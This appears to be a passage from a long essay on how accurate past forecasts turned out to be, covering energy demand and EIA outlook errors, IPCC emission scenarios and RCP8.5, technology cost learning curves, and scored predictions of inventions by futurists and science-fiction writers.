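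A forecast's apparent accuracy can depend heavily on when it is checked. The 1963 forecast's growth rate was too low for the 1960s and too high for the 1970s. These errors cancelled, as errors did in several of the early climate projections, so the forecast was almost exactly right for 1980 and would have been scored a success after 20 years. By 2000 it was 37% too high.

More elaborate models did not solve the problem. An international institute in Austria spent years and millions of dollars on a model of the world's energy future, and a visiting scholar, Will Keepin, reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator and a few of its input assumptions. The model's projections came largely from the modellers' judgments about its inputs. In a comparison of American electricity companies' forecasts from 1972 to 1982, statistical models with many variables were no more accurate than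 extending a trend or using judgment.

Some forecasts were also meant to persuade. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission projected fast-growing electricity demand to make the case for nuclear power stations. President Nixon's 1973 plan to end oil imports by 1980 came with a graph that had little or no analysis behind it, and imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

Vaclav Smil, a Canadian scholar of energy, reached an even harsher verdict. In *Perils of Long-Range Energy Forecasting* (2000), he reviewed forecasts of total demand, fuel supplies and the spread of new technologies, and found failure in every category. He titled a 2008 letter to *Nature* "Long-range energy forecasts are no more than fairy tales". But Smil chose cases to illustrate his argument, so we can't use his review to estimate what proportion of forecasts failed.

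### The forecasts that came closer

Amory Lovins, a physicist and campaigner for energy efficiency, published a scenario in 1976 that matched total energy use in 2000 almost exactly. He used end-use analysis rather than extending the link between energy and GDP. He asked what people wanted energy for, such as warm rooms and transport, and calculated how little they would need if they used the best equipment that made economic sense.

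Lovins's scenario matched actual energy use around 2000 partly by coincidence. Energy use in the scenario was already falling by then, while actual use had risen by 1.7% a year through the 1990s, and the two crossed near the year used for comparison. The scenario was also wrong about energy sources. Craig and colleagues put renewable energy at 26% of supply in the scenario and 7% in reality, and the scenario included no nuclear power. Lovins was describing a path the country could choose, not the one he expected it to take by default. Still, he was right that the economy could grow without a matching rise in energy use, which nearly everyone else had missed.

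California's energy planners used the same method for a narrower question in the 1970s. Air conditioners had been driving up electricity demand in the Sacramento Valley, but by then almost every household there had one. The planners correctly concluded that demand would grow more slowly, which they could not have learned by extending the past trend.

Experts at the time disagreed about which studies were good. Martin Greenberger and colleagues asked nearly 200 energy specialists to grade the major ones. Those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's study an E for quality, the lowest grade, while those who favoured conservation gave it an A−. The two camps disagreed in the same way about several other studies. The grades mostly reflected what each camp already believed, so they would have been a poor guide to which forecast to use.

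### How a government agency's outlooks have done

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes projections in its *Annual Energy Outlook* and regularly compares old editions with what happened, so its record is more complete than a collection of famous forecasts. The newest comparison, *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), describes the direction and causes of the errors but gives no percentages. The *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) gives percentage errors for outlooks published since 1994.

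In the table, the average miss is averaged over all horizons. The last three columns show how widely the errors scatter (their standard deviation) 1, 10 and 15 years after the first projected year.

| Quantity | Average miss | Projections that were too high | Scatter, 1 year | Scatter, 10 years | Scatter, 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81% | 2.3% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% | 1.6% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
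| Oil use | 10.5% | 73% | 3.2% | 12.0% | 8.6% |
| Natural gas use | 8.9% | 55% | 3.8% | 15.8% | 10.1% |
| Coal use | 36.0% | 80% | 5.3% | 41.3% | 61.6% |
| Carbon dioxide from energy | 14.6% | 80% | 3.2% | 12.2% | 16.0% |

The scatter for oil and gas narrows at 15 years, probably because only the older outlooks can be checked that far ahead, not because forecasting gets easier.

Total energy use was easier to project than use of individual fuels. Power stations have to meet demand, so when EIA projected too much electricity from coal, it tended to project too little from gas. The main surprise was cheap shale gas, which displaced coal in power stations. In some years the United States produced more gas than EIA had projected even in a scenario with abundant supply. EIA also underestimated wind and solar power, partly because it assumed that tax credits would expire on the dates set in law,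 but Congress kept extending them.

Prices were even harder to forecast. After adjusting for inflation, projections missed oil prices by 46% on average and gas prices for power stations by 47%. For oil prices projected ten years ahead, the typical scatter was a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. Projections of electricity prices, which depend on many costs besides fuel, missed by only about 10%. The largest average miss in the 2022 review, 488% for net oil imports, is a poor measure of forecast accuracy because percentage errors can become enormous when the actual value is near zero. Net imports fell to zero and then turned negative in late 2019, when the United States began exporting more oil than it imported.

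The 2002 outlook is an example of this compounding. Its projection of total energy use in 2020 was 40% too high. The pandemic accounts for some of that, but the projection for 2019 was already 29% too high. EIA expected energy use to grow by about 1.5% a year from 2001 to 2019, but it grew by about 0.2%. Most of the gap arose because GDP grew by 2.0% a year rather than the projected 3.0%. The rest came from overestimating energy intensity, which EIA's projections have done 96% of the time.

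### Building error ranges from past mistakes

Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, used an agency's decades of past errors to put error ranges around its new projections. For each horizon, they calculated the standard deviation of the past errors and drew a bell curve of that width around the newest projection. With the scatter in the table above, for example, about two outcomes in three should fall within 8% of a ten-year projection of total energy use.

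They tested this on 18 quantities, such as oil production and electricity sales, using errors up to 2002 to set the ranges for outlooks published from 2003 to 2014. Most of the forecasts they could check looked less than ten years ahead. For almost all the quantities, the bell curves scored significantly better than the outlooks' own high and low scenarios on a measure that extends the Brier score to a whole range of possible values. On average, only 14% of the outcomes fell between the highest and lowest scenarios. The scatter figures above come from this method, which EIA has since adopted for its reviews.

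Kaack and colleagues tried correcting forecasts for past bias, which would mean, for example, subtracting the usual excess if an agency tends to project too much coal. The correction made the forecasts worse for most quantities, because the average error in one period did not carry over to the next.

They also compared the agency's main projection with a forecast of no change, which was more accurate for 10 of the 18 quantities. A line drawn through the previous seven years significantly beat the agency on eight, but the researchers had chosen seven years because it worked best on the test period, so that result has the leakage problem described earlier. The "no change" result doesn't have this problem, but the test years suited that forecast because American electricity demand had nearly stopped growing, and it would have done badly in the 1960s.

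### Emission scenarios: too high, or within the range?

Climate scientists need emissions projections for the whole world over most of a century. The IPCC collects hundreds of scenarios from modelling groups. Some assume that governments adopt climate policies, while others, called "baseline scenarios", assume no such policies. This is a different sense of "baseline" from the one used in scoring.

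Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, compared these no-policy scenarios with emissions from 2005 to 2017. Emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83% of the scenarios behind the IPCC's 2014 report and 73% of the newer set, the shared socioeconomic pathways. They split the gap into the four terms of the Kaya identity and found that the main error was in income per person, which grew more slowly than projected nearly everywhere. Leaving out the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 almost removes this error in rich countries but makes little difference in most others. Population projections were close. Projections of energy intensity were about right globally, but only because regional errors cancelled out. Carbon intensity fell slightly faster than most scenarios assumed.

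Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions*. They compared emissions with four generations of IPCC scenarios, the earliest from 1990, and found no systematic over- or underestimate. Emissions had followed a medium-to-high path well inside the scenarios' range.

Both findings can be true. Burgess and colleagues asked whether growth matched the typical no-policy scenario over 12 years, while Pedersen and colleagues asked whether emissions stayed within the range of scenarios over three decades. The scenarios from the early 2010s range from deep emissions cuts to no policy at all, so only an extraordinary change would have taken emissions outside that range.

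How accurate the scenarios look also depends on the years examined. Emissions grew quickly in the 2000s, and in 2008 Roger Pielke Jr. and two colleagues argued in *Nature* that the IPCC's scenarios were too optimistic because they took large improvements in energy technology for granted. Smil's "fairy tales" letter largely agreed with them in reply. Twelve years later Pielke co-authored the study that found the scenarios too high. Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues, in *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range*, cite such reversals as a reason not to narrow the range whenever the recent trend changes. Detlef van Vuuren helped develop some of the scenarios under test, and Pielke has criticized them for years, so both teams had a stake in the question.

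### The dispute over RCP8.5

The sharpest argument is about one scenario, RCP8.5. For its 2014 report, the IPCC used four "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs), each named after its radiative forcing in 2100. RCP8.5, the highest, reaches 8.5 watts per square metre, more than twice the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Many studies used it to show what would happen if governments did nothing. A 2019 IPCC report on the oceans and ice concentrated on RCP2.6 and RCP8.5, which gives readers the impression that RCP2.6 is the result of action and RCP8.5 the result of inaction.

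Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that this was misleading. Fossil fuel emissions had already fallen below the RCP8.5 path, and the International Energy Agency expected the gap to widen. They recommended RCP4.5 or RCP6.0 as more realistic pictures of a world without much new policy, with about 3°C of warming by 2100. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that year that total emissions up to 2050 would track RCP8.5 more closely than any other pathway. According to Burgess and colleagues, that conclusion depends on emissions from deforestation and other land use being far higher than in any of the newer scenarios.

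The evidence on energy use favours Hausfather and Peters. But RCP8.5 was not an unusual choice when the IPCC adopted it. The median no-policy scenario in the 2014 report was closer to RCP8.5 than to any other RCP. Modellers generally expected fast economic growth and a large expansion of coal, so disagreement among them would not have revealed the error.

In a design for the next round of climate-model runs that first appeared in 2025, van Vuuren and colleagues set the highest emissions path below the newer version of RCP8.5. They judged the old emissions implausible because renewable energy has become cheap, many governments have adopted climate policies, and emissions have grown more slowly. Researchers can still use the old scenario to study how the climate responds to extreme forcing, since a strong signal helps and the emissions don't need to be likely.

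### Are scenarios exempt from scoring?

Modellers often reply to criticism of this kind that a scenario is not a forecast. The EIA describes its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) as a tool for exploring alternative futures, "not a set of predictions". This reply has some merit. Before 1973, planners at Shell wrote scenarios in which a few oil-producing countries gained power over the market. They did not predict the embargo, but Craig and colleagues report that Shell's managers reacted faster when it came.

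A warning can also turn out wrong because people act on it. If a government saves enough energy in response to a projected shortage, the shortage never happens. Interviews with policymakers suggest that some of the 1970s studies did influence policy. This can explain only part of the forecast errors, because the oil shocks would have pushed people to save energy even if no one had published a forecast.

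The reply works best when the modeller stated a condition that later failed to hold. EIA assumes that current laws stay in force, so it can fairly blame some of its overestimates on later efficiency standards. Changes in law don't excuse its errors on the shale boom or on GDP growth, which it projected a full percentage point too high. Emission scenarios have a deeper problem, because population, income, energy intensity and carbon intensity are all assumptions, and emissions are just their product. If all four count as conditions, no outcome could show that the scenario was wrong. A climate projection, by contrast, still has physics to test after its assumed emissions are corrected.

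People who use scenarios also need to know which ones are likely. A city deciding how high to build a sea wall has to give some weight to each path, and if the modellers won't supply the weights, the city's engineers will guess them or plan for the scenario that appears most often in the literature. A set of scenarios also implies that the future will probably fall somewhere inside it, which can be checked. Outcomes have so far fallen within the IPCC's sets, but they usually fell outside EIA's narrower ranges. When van Vuuren and colleagues removed the old high path because it had become implausible, they were making a judgment about probability.

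## Can a technology's falling cost be extrapolated, and do experts do better?

The EIA's projections of oil and gas prices were off by nearly half on average. Fuel prices don't follow a steady trend, but the costs of some manufactured goods do. Transistors, solar panels and batteries have become cheaper by a fairly constant percentage a year for decades, and several research teams have tested forecasts that extend such trends. For goods whose cost was already falling steadily, these forecasts have mostly been more accurate than those from experts or energy models. But most technologies show no such fall, and the range of plausible costs becomes very wide more than ten years ahead.

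### Two rules for a falling cost

Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use the name for any cost that falls by the same percentage each year, and forecasters of AI continue trends in computing power in much the same way. The formula is:

cost after t years = cost today × (1 − yearly fall)ᵗ

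A product that costs $100 and gets 10% cheaper each year will cost 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or $35, after ten years.

Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aeroplanes in 1936, linked the fall to experience instead of time. Under Wright's law, or the experience curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

later cost = cost today × (cumulative output today ÷ later cumulative output)ʷ

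The exponent w measures how strongly cost responds to cumulative output. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates it at 0.38 for solar panels. Each doubling of cumulative output therefore multiplies the cost by 0.5 to the power 0.38, or about 0.77, a fall of 23%. If cumulative output grows eightfold (three doublings), a $100 panel will cost about $45.

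The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things. But cheaper goods also sell better, so falling costs may cause some of the increase in output. This matters to a government that subsidizes panels in the hope of making them cheaper, because the subsidy works only if higher output lowers costs.

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same answer when output grows at a steady rate. In the solar data of Lafond and colleagues, cumulative output grew by about 37% a year, so it doubled every 2.2 years. A 23% fall in price with each doubling is about 11% a year, which matches the average yearly fall in the data. If the growth of output halved, Wright's law would predict a fall of about 6% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 11%. Wright's law therefore gives a projection that depends on how much people buy, while Moore's law gives an unconditional forecast.

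### Testing the rules on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both rules and four other formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer memory and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. For every possible starting year, they fitted each formula to the data from before that year and forecast the cost in every later year.

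One rival formula, which made cost depend on both time and cumulative output, fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that it was dropped. The other five did about equally well, with Wright's law slightly ahead and Moore's law close behind. A formula based only on the current year's output, which treats progress as economies of scale, was worse at short horizons. The fitted error curve implies that a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty.

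This comparison gave Wright's law an advantage, because the researchers used the actual output of later years in its forecasts, which a forecaster at the time would have had to predict. Lafond and colleagues did the same when they tested 51 technologies, and Wright's law still only slightly outperformed Moore's. When one rule's forecast was far off, the other's was usually far off in the same direction.

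The data could not show which rule was better because output grew roughly exponentially in nearly every case. Nagy and colleagues suspected that Moore's law would do worse over longer periods. Computing's rate of improvement had risen over several decades, and they had no good examples of technologies whose output stopped growing exponentially.

### How wide should the range be?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much error to expect from Moore's law. They treated each year's change in cost as the average fall plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, because a year of unusually high costs raises the starting point for every later year. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. It leads to a rule for the error, measured in logarithms so that a forecast twice too high counts the same as one twice too low:

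expected squared error = K² × (h + h² ÷ m)

Here h is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term, h, comes from future shocks. The second, h² ÷ m, comes from error in the estimated trend, since even a small error in the yearly rate builds up over the forecast. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket is 30 with six years of data (five yearly changes) and 13 with 34 years.

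Farmer and Lafond tested the rule on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon as the rule predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so they then let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next year. This brought the predicted errors into line with the actual ones, partly because they had chosen the 63% to make the two match.

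In their solar example, panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, the logarithm of the cost had fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, K was 0.15 and m was 33. The middle forecast for ten years ahead is 0.82 × e⁻¹, or $0.30, and the expected error in logarithms is 0.15 × √13, or 0.54. About 95% of outcomes fall within twice that error, which is a factor of about 3 in either direction, so the range is $0.10 to $0.89. The table gives this calculation for ten and 25 years, with and without the carry-over.

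| Target year | Middle forecast ($ per watt) | 95% range, simple rule | 95% range with carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (10 years ahead) | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.89 | 0.07 to 1.29 |
| 2038 (25 years ahead) | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.49 | 0.004 to 1.01 |

With the carry-over, the highest plausible price in 2038 is more than 200 times the lowest. Yet the chance that panels would cost at least as much as in 2013 is about 8% for 2023 and 3% for 2038. As the horizon lengthens, the forecast becomes more reliable about the direction of change but less reliable about the amount. The 25-year range also exceeds the 20 years that the main test covered. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall a little less than forecast.

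The range leaves out errors that come from measuring the wrong thing. *Levelized cost-based learning analysis of utility-scale wind and solar* gives an example from American wind power, where the cost of building a wind farm fell by 7% with each doubling of output. Applying that rate to the 1982 cost of wind electricity would have produced a 2020 projection almost four times too high, because the cost of the electricity fell by 15% per doubling. Construction costs do not capture all the ways wind technology can improve.

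Forecasters must also decide whose production experience counts toward lowering a producer's costs. Chinese and European factories might learn from each other's output or only from their own, and the same is true of factories making different designs. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that, for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, different reasonable assumptions about this lead to very different cost projections, even with the same learning rate.

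### Experts against formulas

Formulas use only past data, while experts may know about a new factory or a laboratory result that has not yet affected prices. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether this knowledge helps. They took six energy technologies whose future costs specialists had already estimated, with ranges. They then made forecasts from similar dates using four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, and compared both sets with actual costs in 2019.

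The formulas did better overall. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which tended to be narrower. In CMCC's press release about the work, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, Meng adds that the formulas' middle forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But both methods overestimated costs in five of the six cases.

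Six technologies is a small sample, and all six are in the energy industry, where many governments were supporting clean power in the same decade. The longest forecasts covered only ten years. Meng and colleagues do not conclude that formulas beat experts in general. Forecasting tournaments have also included questions on hydrogen and carbon capture, but they compare people with each other more than with formulas.

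Both experts and trend extrapolation can underestimate how fast a technology's cost will fall, as happened with wind power. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that most experts surveyed in 2015 did not foresee how fast costs would fall over the next five years. During that time the cost of electricity from American onshore wind farms fell by an estimated 35 to 46% per doubling of output, two to four times the long-run rate, so extrapolating the old trend would also have been too pessimistic. When researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the experts expected costs in 2050 to be half what they had predicted five years earlier.

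Experts may publish forecasts that are more cautious than their private beliefs because they fear ridicule. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* (2021), the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir argued that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that fast. If he is right, a survey cannot separate experts' caution from their beliefs.

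The same pattern has recently appeared with batteries. A database of 1,100 expert forecasts pointed to a price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025), battery packs reached that price in 2024.

### The solar projections

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected past projections of the cost of solar electricity. The projections came from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, and from integrated assessment models, the large models of the energy system and economy that produce many of the IPCC's emission scenarios. They plotted only the projections that assumed the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress, and even these were consistently higher than the costs that followed.

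They also looked at 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of building solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The cost actually fell 15% a year. The table shows what each rate implies over the decade, along with a fall of 10% a year, which is roughly solar's long-run rate.

| | Yearly fall | Cost in 2020 as a share of cost in 2010 |
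|---|---|---|
| Average model projection | 2.6% | 77% |
| Most optimistic model projection | under 6% | over 54% |
| Long-run trend | 10% | 35% |
| Actual | 15% | 20% |

The average projection was nearly four times too high. It missed by 57 percentage points and the trend by 15, so the models' skill against the trend was about −2.8. This comparison is somewhat favorable to the trend, because researchers calculated the 10% with data from after 2010. But Way and colleagues also point to a forecast published in 2010 that used Wright's law and was far more accurate than any of the IEA's or the modelling teams' projections from that time.

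Many of the models already included Wright's law, but modellers limited how quickly solar power could grow and set "floor costs", below which the price could never fall. Without these restrictions, a model with perfect foresight would project solar panels being built faster than any real industry could build them, because building many early makes later ones cheap. Way and colleagues found floors published between 1997 and 2020, and actual costs had repeatedly fallen below them. They know of no evidence for such floors.

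The models also projected fewer panels than people installed, which probably accounts for some of the error. Correcting for this, as researchers corrected the old climate projections for forcing, would be too lenient because most integrated assessment models calculate the number of panels themselves.

The IEA and the modelling teams did better on established fuels, whose prices have no long-run trend. Their solar errors were all on the pessimistic side, and *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) concludes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions.

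Extrapolation did much worse at forecasting how much solar power people would use. Farmer and Lafond extended the growth trend and calculated that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In an optimistic IEA scenario from the same period, solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2026, solar was still far short of 20% of the world's energy. Farmer and Lafond had given their 20% figure without an error range, and had warned that output was more likely than cost to depart from a steady trend.

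Wright's law needs a forecast of output before it can forecast cost. Sales of a successful product usually follow an S-curve, growing exponentially for years and then levelling off as the market fills up. Battery prices have fallen by 28% with each doubling of output, and production has grown by 60% a year. Continuing both trends from 2024 to 2050 would give a price of about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 2025 battery study forecasts $27, so it must assume that growth slows. Way and colleagues also built S-curves into their forecasts. Even if the world replaces fossil fuels quickly, their 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 runs from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

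### Technologies that did not get cheaper

Nuclear power began at about the same time as solar power, but its cost moved in the opposite direction. Farmer and Lafond report that electricity from American nuclear plants generally became two or three times as expensive over the decades they studied. For several decades, experts forecast costs at about a third of their actual level. Experts therefore underestimated both the rise in nuclear power's cost and the fall in solar's.

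Some costs also stop falling, or do not fall at all. Coal-fired power stations became cheaper to build for most of the twentieth century, but their costs started to rise around 1980. Coal itself costs about what it did in 1890, after adjusting for inflation. Mining methods have improved, but miners have had to dig less accessible coal. The cost of carbon capture has not fallen in about 50 years of commercial use. According to Way and colleagues, the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant.

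A pause in a trend can be hard to distinguish from its end. Solar prices rose in the years before 2009 because materials became expensive. Industry experts correctly told Nagy and colleagues that the rise would be short-lived. Prices rose again in early 2021, when polysilicon, the main raw material for panels, became scarce.

These cases lead to the main objection to the backtests, that they mostly cover technologies that got cheaper. Researchers took most of the data from published studies of experience curves, and people rarely write such studies about products that never got cheaper. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their 51 technologies are not a representative sample, and say they know of no database that is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and corn. They based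 this choice on each technology's whole history, including the years they then forecast, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen.

Farmer and Lafond reply that they did not remove technologies whose trends changed partway through, so the measured errors already reflect those changes. They also repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time leaving out a random half of the technologies, and the errors grew with the forecast horizon in the same way each time.

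Both replies are fair but limited. The random test shows that a few unusual products did not drive the result, but it can't show how the formula would have done on products that were never in the data. A product that got cheaper for ten years and then stopped might have failed the significance test and been left out of the data, yet forecasters need to worry about exactly that kind of case. The published error ranges are therefore probably too narrow for a technology whose cost has only recently started to fall. There are also fewer independent tests than papers, because J. Doyne Farmer co-wrote four of the studies described here and Rupert Way co-wrote the comparison with experts.

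Experts may be more useful for judging which technologies will get cheaper than for estimating the costs themselves. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's parts were and how much engineers had to adapt them to each site, then projected costs from the past experience curves of technologies with similar ratings. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs. All three had become cheaper, so it remains unclear whether the method would have identified in advance a technology that did not, such as nuclear power.

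## How often did predictions of particular inventions come true on time?

Predictions of particular inventions are harder to score than predictions of a number, such as the price of a solar panel, where the error can be measured directly. To score a forecast that household robots will be on sale by 2000, someone has to decide what counts as a household robot, and whether one that goes on sale in 2002 makes the forecast nearly right or wrong. There is also usually no trend line to use as a baseline. The closest equivalent to predicting "no change" is predicting that the invention will not exist by the date, and that simple rule can be hard to beat.

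### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*. A biographer of Kahn, quoted by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), called it "the fundamental text" of futurology. The book lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by the end of the century, from personal pagers to artificial moons that would light large areas at night.

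For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had a panel of technologists and futurists grade Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts. The panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, and Karnofsky puts the share at about 45%. The forecasts were therefore wrong about 55 times, while someone who predicted in 1967 that none of the 100 would arrive by 2000 would have been wrong about 45 times. Against that baseline, Kahn and Wiener's skill is 1 − 55/45, or about −0.2.

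The forecasters were also overconfident. Muehlhauser took "very likely" to mean a probability of 90 to 95%. If they had given every item 90% and 45 of the 100 had come true, their Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% each time.

About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Albright suggests that computing and communications equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could see which uses would become affordable. But he divided the 100 forecasts among nine fields, an average of 11 each, so the 80% may be based on only a dozen or so forecasts.

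### Weapons for 2020

Forecasters of military technology seem to have done much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts, nearly all for 2020, from five 1990s sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". The average score was 0.76.

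The test was lenient in some ways and strict in others. A technology counted if any advanced country had a fully tested prototype, even if no army used it, and the researchers left out forecasts too vague to grade. But they also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available", and the scientists gave their verdicts before 2020.

The score also leaves out technologies that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti consider this the study's most serious limitation, because an army can lose a war to a weapon it did not expect. Both held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory, so they had reason to welcome their conclusion that long-range forecasts can guide research spending.

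Forecasts about information technology were again more accurate. The 38 forecasts about sensors, computing, communications and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004 if a half-true forecast counts as a hit, and 0.035 if it doesn't). Forecasts about weapons for use against visible targets did worst, at 0.50, partly because the forecasters contradicted one another. For example, the novel had an aircraft firing an electromagnetic gun, while another author said that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles would have such guns.

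### Existing by a date, or arriving on the date

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found far lower success rates in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. According to Kott and Perconti, the study found that 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range ones.

Much of the difference between 14% and 76% may come from the scoring rule. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the stated year. For a forecast made in 2000 about 2020, the event had to happen between 2014 and 2026. If the technology appeared in 2008, the forecast failed under this rule, but the Army scientists would have scored it as fully correct because they asked only whether the technology existed by 2020.

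Fye's team tested nine features of the forecasts and found that only the time horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as trend extrapolation, were the most accurate about dates. Experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to name a date that was too late as one that was too early, so adding a few years to each forecast would not have improved accuracy. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, though the reason was not clear from the data. All three studies found this pattern, but they are not independent tests because they all cover decades in which computer chips were rapidly getting cheaper.

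### Three science-fiction writers

In 2022 Karnofsky had Arb Research, a consultancy, score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate forecasts. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and none of their fiction, and graded each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, counting near misses as ambiguous. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and its last column treats the ambiguous ones as wrong.

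| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, ambiguous left out | Share right, ambiguous counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Most of the predictions had no clear date, and Arb generally assigned those the writer's average horizon, so the table provides little evidence about timing. Only 25 predictions had a definite date, concerned the technology itself and seemed difficult to the graders. Of those, 11 were right, seven were wrong and seven were ambiguous.

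Karnofsky found Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's poor and Clarke's somewhere in between. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky concedes that there is no clear benchmark for a "fine" record, but he argues that these writers were mostly guessing off the cuff and still got nearly half right. He thinks a 50% hit rate on hard questions would be enough to take forecasts of transformative AI seriously. He had a stake in the answer because he had already been arguing that AI could make this the most important century.

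Luu, the blogger who took his futurists from Wikipedia's list, thinks this reading is too generous. He counts a near miss as a miss. He also objects that Arb marked as right some statements that were hardly predictions, such as that something "may well" happen or that an existing trend would continue. He gave far lower scores of 10% for the business futurist Patrick Dixon, 7% for the inventor Ray Kurzweil and 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku. He found several others too vague to score.

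Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* provides a third set of grades, using language models to extract and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. Of the ten extracted predictions that matched Arb's, the models gave seven the same grade as Arb, and their grades were also generally lower. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the models' grades closer to Arb's, so the true disagreement is probably larger.

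Hit rates also depend on how bold the predictions are. Luu points to the economist Bryan Caplan, who won all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against people who had made extreme claims. This strategy takes good judgment, but it would not have helped anyone predict a new invention such as the smartphone.

### One prediction, two verdicts

The widest disagreement is over Kurzweil, whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for that year and judged 115 correct and another 12 "essentially correct", or 86% in all. Months earlier he had counted 108 predictions in the same book and judged 102 of them correct or essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. The number of predictions depends on how the grader divides up the sentences.

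Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had outside volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). By Karnofsky's account, they rated about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. In a later exercise on the predictions for 2019, almost three times as many were false as true. Luu's 7% is four right out of 59, from a list that mixed predictions for 2009 and 2019 with a few others.

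Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people who spoke different languages would commonly use translating telephones. He conceded that none were on sale as of June 2009. Within months, though, several phone apps could translate speech, and one became the top iPhone app in Japan a few days after its launch there. He thought the prediction held up because he had written that the phones would be "commonly used", not ubiquitous. Luu marked it wrong because the technology was close to useless in 2010, and even in 2022 he thought it was good for little more than helping a tourist get around.

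Phone makers have since built live call translation into their handsets, but it became good enough for ordinary use more than a decade later than Kurzweil predicted.

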